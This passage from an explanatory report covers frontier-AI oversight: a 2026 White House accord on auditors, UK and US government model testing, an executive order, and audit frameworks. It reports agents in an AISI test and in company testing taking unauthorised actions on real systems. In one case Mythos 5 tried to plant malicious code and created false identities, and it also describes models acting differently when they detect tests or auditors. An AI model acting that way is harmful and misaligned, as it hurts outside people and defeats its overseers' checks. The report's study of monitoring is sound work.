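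That condition applies only when Illinois accepts a federal substitute, so it can't stop Congress from overriding the state's law without requiring any audit. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) criticises the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, for its lack of "truly independent verification". If Congress passed a law with that weakness and barred states from regulating frontier developers, the Illinois audit requirement would end. If the federal law set only a minimum standard, Illinois could keep its requirement. The duty doesn't begin until 2028, so Congress could abolish it before anyone has carried out an audit.

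## The White House accord and the federal bills

No federal law requires frontier developers to let an outsider check their safety work. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary agreement under which each company should hire an independent auditor or evaluator. The White House calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI). The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, which quotes much of the text.

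The accord is 308 words long (Burke, 2026, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*), and one of its two pages holds the signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed the EU code of practice, did not sign the accord.

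The signing followed months of security incidents. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents.

### The four layers

The accord describes "four layers of controls and audits" for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The last column of the table applies them to a hypothetical monitor that watches a company's AI agents and raises an alarm when an agent tries to break into a system.

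| Layer | What the company should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking other systems | Engineers run the monitor and stop any agent that sets it off |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults | A separate team stages break-in attempts and counts how many the monitor catches |
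| External auditor or evaluator | Have an independent party assess whether the controls work | An outside firm stages its own attempts, or inspects the team's records |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the other three, receive their reports and ensure that someone fixes any faults | Directors compare the two counts and ask about the attempts the monitor missed |

Large US companies already organise their financial reporting in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee of the board. But the accord has no equivalent of the legal tests of independence that listed companies must meet, or of the public regulator that inspects the accounting firms.

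The board committee may be the most useful layer. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It would be harder to keep such warnings from directors who heard directly from the internal team and the outside auditor. The directors may not be independent, though, because a founder who controls most of a company's votes can usually choose them.

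The outside party assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose the company wants its monitor to catch 90% of break-in attempts. The auditor stages 1,000 attempts and the monitor catches 930, so it passes. If the company had aimed for 60%, a monitor that caught 650 would also pass. If agents made 500 real attempts a year and these resembled the staged ones, the first monitor would miss about 35 and the second about 175.

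The company can also choose what kind of outsider to hire. An auditor might check records to confirm that the internal team ran its tests, while an evaluator might test the monitor directly. Either would satisfy the accord, but only the evaluator would produce a new measurement to compare with the company's own.

### What the text leaves out

The accord as signed has no deadlines, no penalties and no enforcer. It also doesn't define "independent", so a company could satisfy its wording with an auditor that earned most of its income from other contracts with that company. The EU code of practice excludes evaluators who depend on the developer financially or operationally, and Illinois bars financial interests between a developer and its auditor.

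The four layers also do not specify how much the outsider may see or whether anyone beyond the board will read the results. A company could therefore keep an unfavourable assessment private, as some New York employers did with their bias audits.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The White House announced no mechanism to enforce it, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and accepted that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

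The promises could still gain some legal force through other laws. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and breaking a public promise can count as deception. California's law on frontier developers may be a more direct route, because large developers must follow the safety plans they publish. Although the accord includes no request to do so, a developer could add the promise of an external auditor to its plan, and would then have to keep that promise or risk a penalty.

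### The dates agreed in December

The companies agreed their first deadlines on 3 December 2026, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, which is also called the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each committed to do.

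| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when they will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Finish setting their own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee to review compliance |

If one of the six companies has no auditor on 1 January, it has missed a public deadline, although outsiders may not know unless the companies name the firms they hire. The commitment on the board meeting is weaker because the companies only "will aim" to hold it, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

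The companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have any minimum standards for the auditors to check against. The board committees are supposed to review compliance by the day those standards are due. An auditor hired on 31 December would have at most a month to work before that review, so the directors may have little to read except the company's own account. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

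The White House's December statement also describes the auditor's job differently from the signed text. Under the signed text, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work. The statement refers to hiring an auditor to "monitor model safety", which sounds continuous and seems to concern the models themselves. That would be a larger job, and a company that wanted only the assessment of its controls could cite the text it signed.

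### What evaluators had asked for

Eleven days before the signing, more than 100 researchers and practitioners published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on how outside evaluation should work. Embedded evaluators work temporarily inside a company, with access similar to its staff's. Several technology executives had just called for such arrangements, and the signatories wanted to settle the terms. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, who all signed in a personal capacity.

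The signatories asked every frontier company to let evaluators examine its models, any serious incidents, and how it trains, deploys and oversees its systems. The accord meets few of the five minimum conditions the signatories set.

| Condition | What the evaluators want | What the accord provides |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | No ownership or control by a frontier company, no other significant business with one, no payment that depends on the findings, and full editorial control | The word "independent", without a definition |
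| Several evaluators | More than one organisation, covering different risks and free to report disagreements | One auditor or evaluator is enough |
| Transparency | Disclosure of methods, findings, access and terms, and direct contact with the board | Reports to a board committee, but no publication |
| Protection from retaliation | Safeguards against lawsuits and loss of funding after unwelcome findings | Nothing |
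| Access | The same systems, data, tools and premises as senior staff who do comparable work, and private conversations with employees | Nothing specific |

Under the condition on payment, evaluators could still charge the company a fee, provided the fee didn't depend on what they found. The ban on other significant business would affect more firms. A large consultancy that already advised Google on its cloud services, for instance, would probably have to give up that work before it could evaluate Google's models.

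Two of the conditions directly affect whether anyone could reproduce a result. The signatories want evaluators to publish their evidence as well as their conclusions, with companies allowed to remove material only temporarily and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. The signatories also want several evaluators to report where their conclusions differ. If one firm found that the agent monitor caught 93% of staged attempts and another found 70%, at least one of the tests would need explaining. A company with a single auditor under the accord would never learn of the gap.

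Companies would have reasonable objections to some of this. An evaluator with a senior employee's access could leak trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, and each additional evaluator adds to that risk. The signatories allow for customers' data and for redactions, but they don't explain who would settle disputes over what to remove.

Many of the signatories also stand to gain, because they lead organisations that evaluate AI systems and would get more work if companies accepted the conditions. But most of the conditions would also constrain evaluators, by restricting their other business and exposing their methods to criticism. The AI Evaluator Forum has set out similar terms in a standard called AEF-1, which a few evaluators have begun to use.

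A test could meet all five conditions and still be poor. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that reliable evaluations are hard to construct, and this applies to independent evaluators too. An evaluator with complete freedom and full access might stage break-in attempts much cruder than anything a capable agent would try, then report that the monitor works well. Publication would at least let other experts notice that the attempts were too crude.

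### The case for self-policing

The administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, and the vice president praised this preference on the day of the signing (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump argued that frontier models are so complex that outsiders would struggle to examine them. In his view, the companies understood they had to police themselves, and the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misused the technology. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

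Complexity is a good reason not to write detailed technical rules into law, since the people who build a model know most about it and the rules would soon be out of date. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters that technical progress had already overtaken the proposals in an earlier report by the House's AI task force, and that agreement on new ones was hard to reach. But complexity is a weaker argument against outside checks, and the accord itself relies on an outside auditor. The agencies Trump named mostly act after someone has committed a crime, so they would do little to find a fault in a company's agent monitor before an agent got past it.

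Speed is a better argument for the accord. If the companies keep to their dates, all six will have an external auditor a full year before Illinois's compulsory audits begin in January 2028. The accord did not have to wait for Congress, and the companies may learn what a useful audit involves before a legislature fixes the details. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" but notes that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

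Zuckerberg, one of the signatories, said the accord wasn't the only thing the companies would ever do. Amodei, another signatory, called it "a start" and said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

The main objection is that developers are least likely to keep a voluntary promise when doing so would hurt their business. For example, an auditor might report a serious fault a week before a major release, just as a competitor is about to launch a similar model. The accord asks the board committee to ensure that the fault is fixed, but does not ask it to delay the release until then. Duball quotes Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, as telling NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

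Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, raises a further objection. In an opinion article in *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) describes a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Her company would benefit from an accreditation requirement, but her question is fair, because the accord lets a company hire any firm it considers suitable. The UK has at least begun accrediting the bodies that certify AI management systems.

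### Proposals in Congress

A federal law could make the accord's promises legally binding, but Trump opposes new AI legislation and Congress is divided. On 29 September, the day of the signing, opponents blocked a bill that would have made review mandatory. The Great American AI Act, which has a part on independent verification, is still a draft. Critics have already said that the FRONTIER Act's outside checks are weak.

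Anthropic wrote its own proposal and circulated it in Congress before Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

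The lack of a licence matters most when the developer picks its own evaluator. A licence would limit that choice to approved firms, as the proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would in New York. The argument against licensing is that there are few competent evaluators and no settled methods to test them on. A licence could keep out small research groups that know the models well, and favour large firms that are good at paperwork.

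Most useful findings would fall far short of the court test. Suppose an evaluator finds that a company's monitor misses a third of staged break-in attempts. The company ought to fix such a serious fault, but the government couldn't block the model on that evidence alone, because it hardly proves that a catastrophe is imminent. The high threshold does protect developers from officials who might block a model for political reasons or because of one disputed test. A law could keep that protection and still give lesser findings some effect, for instance by requiring the company to fix the fault by a set date and have the evaluator repeat the test.

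## Government testing of frontier models in the UK and US

The UK and US governments have tested frontier models themselves since before the White House accord. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) often receive a model before the public does, but neither certifies it or approves its release. Both institutions look mainly for abilities that threaten security, so the screening tool's vendor couldn't use their results to learn how the language model treats women's CVs.

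### The two institutes

The British government set up AISI in 2023, after the first global summit on AI safety. Leading developers voluntarily let it test their models before release (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). AISI has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model.

The US centre was also founded in 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute. It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and became CAISI in June 2025, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match the administration's new term for AI, "super intelligence". *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. Most of the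 events below happened while the centre was still called CAISI.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes testing models before and after release, with some tests able to take place in classified environments. Developers frequently supply models with reduced or no safeguards. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

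| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Developers' consent | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Main subjects | What the most advanced models can do and how people could misuse them | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and the capabilities and possible backdoors of foreign models |
| Type of access | Models before release; AISI can switch off developers' filters against cyberattacks | Models before release, often without their usual safeguards |
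| What it publishes | Selected results, and a report on an incident in its own testing | Some assessments, including one of a Chinese model |

CAISI's freedom to publish is limited. In June 2026, officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. But the centre's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. The pause may have covered only American models, or may have ended.

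### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. The order gives the central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence and cybersecurity. Officials must develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director then decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

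A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets that description. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to improve their defences.

The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 March 2027, the government's access could begin on 30 January. The EU code of practice treats 20 business days, or about four weeks, as enough for most external tests, so a full 30 days would be workable. But the order sets no minimum, so a developer that offered three days would be within its terms.

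An earlier draft, which the administration dropped in May, allowed up to 90 days. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

The order expressly rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence for new models. A commentator at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued in its *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the programme amounted to licensing anyway. By 26 June, the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model because of security fears, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few US companies at the government's request. These cases show that a developer deciding whether to volunteer for a test had to consider what the government might do if it refused, though they don't show that the order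 itself gave officials a veto.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the framework for this voluntary access. A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, the administration met with companies to discuss the framework, but it had no plan to publish the text. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details.

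*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would exempt cheaper models whose developers let others download them. The framework's text isn't public, so a small developer can't tell which models count as cheap. Semafor pointed out that companies left out of the briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in.

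There are good reasons to keep the cyber tests secret, since published tasks soon lose their value and a list of the abilities that most worry the NSA might help attackers. The order classifies the tests and the threshold for a covered model, but not the framework. When Axios asked about publication, the White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

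On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from Americans for Prosperity to the Center for American Progress, asked Trump to release the framework. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they accepted that the government might need to withhold some portions. But they argued that Congress needed the text to write AI laws, and warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' position. The argument for releasing at least part of it is strong, because rules on confidentiality agreements and the choice of partners would reveal little about how to attack a computer.

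Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request, but the government still refused to release the main documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

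The government refused on 30 October, withholding all 60 pages of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index, which lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government cited several exemptions for this document, including Exemption 1, which protects classified information. This is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless only part of the document is classified or the administration classified it later.

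The framework was still unpublished in early November 2026. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. By then, the second question had caused a dispute with the UK.

### The White House and the UK testers

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it the next day. A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models.

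Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, the second time in a month that it had not submitted a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad.

On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position and would again let American developers give AISI early access to their models. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) called the change a sign of a softer stance on international safety work. AISI may have gone without new models for longer than 17 days, since that is only the time between the two news reports. The change allowed the companies to share their models but did not require them to, and neither company immediately commented.

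The American request had a reasonable purpose. A model that is good at finding software flaws is dangerous to anyone who hasn't yet fixed them, and every extra tester makes a leak slightly more likely. But AISI might find a problem that the American testers miss, and if it receives the model only after release, the developer can't fix that problem before customers start using the model.

AISI's access depended on both the developer and the developer's government. Stan reports that the US government had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, so the company had good reason to take a request from that government seriously. AISI had no contractual or legal right to insist on its test. A British company relying on AISI to examine the language model in its products would have had no remedy either.

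A legal right of access would solve only part of this problem. Parliament could require developers to submit their models before selling them in the UK, and the EU's AI Office can already demand access to models on the European market. But a developer might postpone its British launch, or the US government might forbid the transfer. It is also difficult to compel some of the help that comes with cooperation, such as engineers explaining why a test failed. The main advantage of a legal duty is that a company that refused would have to do so openly and face a penalty. The British government's October promise to support AI verification included no such duty.

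### What outsiders can repeat

AISI publishes enough about some tests for outsiders to judge how far to rely on them. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that this earlier Anthropic model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also gave it ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. The model completed the attack three times and averaged 22 steps per attempt.

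Three successes in ten attempts show that the model can carry out the attack, but give only a rough estimate of how often it would succeed. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. A second laboratory could have had one success in ten attempts, or six, without contradicting AISI's result. Even if two laboratories made 100 attempts each, chance alone could explain the difference between success rates of 30% and 40%.

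A second laboratory would also need the means to run the test. Inspect, a free, open-source software package that AISI released in 2024, makes some of this easier. An evaluator specifies the tasks, how the model may attempt them (for instance, which tools it can use) and how to score the answers. The software then runs the test and logs the model's inputs and outputs. If AISI publishes a test in this form, a university can rerun it or check the code for mistakes.

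Inspect doesn't give the university everything else it needs, as the table shows.

| What a second laboratory needs | Public test of a model on sale | AISI test before release, with private tasks | Classified US cyber test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test software | Free, if the test uses Inspect | Free, if the test uses Inspect | Only from the government |
| Tasks | Public | Only from AISI | Only from the government |
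| The same version of the model | From the developer, while it remains on sale | Only with the developer's consent | Only with the developer's consent |
| Score that triggers action | Often none | Often none | Classified |

A second team with security clearance could reproduce a classified test and report whether it got a consistent result, without publishing any of the tasks. An allied institute such as AISI would be an obvious candidate, but it can't do this if the US government withholds the model or the test.

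EA Crux Project identifies the British and American institutes' test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the first joint evaluation by the two governments. The institutes examined the upgraded version in late 2024, covering biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. They ran separate, complementary tests, which covered more ground but did not show how closely their results would agree. To measure that, both institutes would have to run the same tasks on the same version of the model with the same settings.

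### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's tests took harmful action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

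AISI found 19 unauthorised actions in ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to push for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%) included at least one unauthorised action. These shares aren't reliable failure rates. Later agents found and used accounts an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear impossible to complete within the permitted limits. AISI doesn't think the faulty prompt fully explains the behaviour, because agents also broke the limits when they had the correct instructions.

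AISI said it had not anticipated how far the agents would go. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no filters attacked real targets. AISI has accepted part of this criticism, admitting that it hadn't reconsidered internet access quickly enough as models improved and had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It promised tighter network controls and live monitoring. AISI also scanned about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. NIST has since issued its own practices for handling incidents in training and evaluation.

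AISI had the records of every run, so it could establish what the agents did, but explaining why they did it was harder. It couldn't be certain when an agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed the scenario was fictional, and described its analysis to date as mixed. It also couldn't say how likely such behaviour was outside a test.

Anthropic faced a similar question when it investigated separate security incidents of its own, one of which also involved Mythos 5. It concluded that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret signs that it was on the real internet. It also found "recklessness", meaning a willingness to do harm to complete a task. These faults may need different remedies. Clearer evidence that a target is real might help a model that has misjudged its situation, but not one that knows the target is real and attacks anyway. Anthropic's findings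 can't show which of these happened in AISI's test, but AISI could check both explanations against its own records.

AISI blamed part of the behaviour on its own test, and Anthropic found serious faults in its own model. These conclusions were against each organisation's interest, which makes both accounts more credible, but neither organisation was independent of the events it examined. Anthropic brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, under an agreement that runs for an initial eight weeks. AISI also planned a review by METR, and was still settling the scope when it published its report.

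An independent reviewer could not safely repeat the original test, because that would mean exposing real people to the agents again. A simulation is safer, but a model may behave differently if it detects one. A newer model might therefore behave well in the simulation either because its developer corrected the fault or because the model detected the test.

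## Proposals for independent audits of AI companies

AISI and CAISI mostly test what a model can do. Checking whether a developer keeps its safety promises also requires examining the company, including its unpublished tests and the models it uses only in-house. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), is probably the most detailed proposal for doing this. Some of the group work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which would gain business if developers adopted the proposal.

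### Examining the whole company

Under the proposal, auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. They would need "deep, secure access to non-public information" because developers often have good reasons to keep such information confidential. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social effects such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

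An audit can be accurate about one system but misleading about the company as a whole, a problem Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. The auditor may examine the flagship product and miss a riskier model that staff use internally. The developer may loosen a filter after the test. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. A company may also protect its public product well but store the model weights carelessly, so that a thief could run the model without safeguards.

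Auditors would examine training records, the use of computing power, minutes of decisions and incident reports, and would interview staff. To protect secrets, they could work on the company's premises or divide the most sensitive material among themselves. If a company refused access without a good reason, auditors should draw adverse conclusions, as financial auditors do.

Under the proposal, audits should also be reproducible. A second auditor with the unredacted report and the same access should be able to repeat the key steps and reach similar conclusions, except where the first auditor used secret techniques. Auditors should record their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results. Brundage and colleagues also want someone to measure how often auditors agree when given the same evidence.

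The proposal covers only companies that develop frontier AI. The supplier of the screening tool's language model would be audited, but the tool's vendor would not.

### Four levels of assurance

The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a justified conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
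| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Most of what the company says | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view of the model's workings, samples of logs, incident records, interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't deceiving the auditor | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release rules for this product |
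| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, relevant decisions and staff, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this for several independent teams, plus inspections of buildings and hardware at short notice | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat or found a flaw in well-studied cryptography | The company has kept to an agreed restriction, even allowing for attempts to evade it |

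In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 immediately achievable, and counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year if developers and auditors invested in it. They guessed that, with large and early investment, AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

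Their rough cost estimates are $300,000–$600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. These are small sums for a company with $500 million in revenue, but they could deter a start-up.

Brundage and colleagues concede that some professions wouldn't call an AAL-1 engagement an audit. The White House accord gives auditors a month before the first board review, which is enough for AAL-1 at best. A statement that a developer has been "independently audited" is therefore incomplete unless it gives the level.

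### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer says that its filter blocks 99% of harmful requests. In the developer's own test, the model answered 20 of 2,000 harmful requests.

At AAL-1, the auditor sends 1,000 harmful requests of its own through the API, and the model answers ten. The 95% confidence interval for the share blocked is 98.2% to 99.5%, which is consistent with the claim. The auditor then switches the filter off and sends the same requests again. The model answers 100, because it has learned to refuse the other 900. The filter therefore stopped 90% of the requests that the model would have answered, and the 99% figure describes the model and filter together. The auditor still relies on the company's word that customers get the same version.

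At AAL-2, the auditor repeats part of the developer's test and reads the records behind it. The records might show that the safeguard blocked 99%, 97% and 93% of requests in three test sets, and that the developer published only the 99% figure. The auditor also attacks the safeguard more persistently and checks that the version it tested matches the one on sale.

At AAL-3, the auditor can see every product. Suppose a fifth of harmful requests arrive through a partner's app with an older filter, and that app blocks only 90% of them. The company's overall block rate is 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 90%, or 97.2%. Continuous monitoring would also show whether the rate fell after an update, and the auditor's certificate would lapse until someone had checked the change.

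At AAL-4, the auditor also has to rule out a hidden copy of the model running without the safeguard. The evidence would include surprise inspections, rewards for employees who report unexplained computing, and cryptographic checks on what the hardware is running.

Even an AAL-4 audit wouldn't determine which requests count as harmful, or whether refusing 99% of them is good enough. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 different wordings would have a 63% chance of getting an answer.

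The model may also behave differently for an auditor. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports an experiment in which the non-profit Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones do not. An auditor testing the safeguard should therefore make its requests look like those of ordinary customers.

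*Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the proposal combines two jobs. One is breaking into a company's systems, which establishes a fact. The other is judging the company's overall risk, which requires weighing many facts, most of them probably reported by the company itself. There may be little benefit in having one organisation do both. The proposal partly allows for this, since a lead auditor could hire specialists to run the tests and take responsibility for the conclusion.

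### The Carnegie Mellon framework

The screening tool's vendor could use a Carnegie Mellon University framework that covers many kinds of AI system. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) sets five requirements for such a framework. It should examine both how people built a system and what the system does, and cover every stage and everyone involved. It should also give assessors clear instructions, recommend specific improvements, and have evidence that it is usable and effective.

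An assessor interviews the system's leaders, designers, developers, deployers and users, as well as people it affects, and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then grades each stage of the work, from deciding whether to use AI to monitoring the finished system. They grade the process and the outcome separately, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". One of the four possible overall verdicts is that the assessor had too little access to judge, which a buyer would find more useful than a vague pass.

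Kim and colleagues define a third party as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. This is looser than the ISO/IEC definition, since an employee from another department of the vendor could qualify.

The researchers tried the framework on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees.

| | Document-tagging tool | Housing assistance tool |
|---|---|---|
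| Organisation | Private company | Public agency |
| People interviewed | 4 | 7 |
| State of the system | Already withdrawn | In testing |
| Example of a problem found | Leaders wanted to show they were doing something with AI, despite scant evidence that the project was feasible | A user had no way to get concrete information on the tool's effects |

In one trial, a participant described "building something that no one was asking for", because the team had not adequately consulted the intended users. Kim and colleagues conclude that assurance may be most valuable before development starts, when a bad idea is still easy to abandon. Staff had left both projects by the time of the interviews and taken some of their knowledge with them.

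The researchers then gave six experts a ten-minute presentation and asked for their opinions. Three had worked at large financial companies, two in the car industry and one at a non-profit. Most found the framework comprehensive and expected professionals to learn it easily. But one thought it was too general, and another said it was less suited to general-purpose AI. A third could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

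This is weak evidence that the framework works, and Kim and colleagues call it exploratory. They ran both trials themselves and used the first to help design the grading scheme. They collected no data on outcomes, such as the systems' recorded performance, so the trials tested only the half of the framework that concerns process. The experts were predicting how the framework would perform, not reporting on their own use of it. The researchers found these six experts through professional contacts and referrals rather than at random. Even unanimous approval from a random sample of six would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with up to 39% of experts disapproving (0.61^6 is about 5%). The accounting and consulting firm PwC, which sells assurance, sponsored the centre that helped fund the work.

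The trials also did not test reproducibility. Some of the experts warned that assessors might judge the same system differently. A useful next trial would have two teams grade one system separately and compare their results.

### What developers want from outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the view of an industry body whose members develop frontier models. It describes outside assessment as a complement to internal work, for use "where appropriate", and gives it three functions:

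- Confirmation means checking the developer's own work, for instance by rerunning its 2,000 harmful requests or examining whether its conclusions follow from the results.
- Robustness means testing the same claim in a different way, such as by inventing new attacks on the safeguard.
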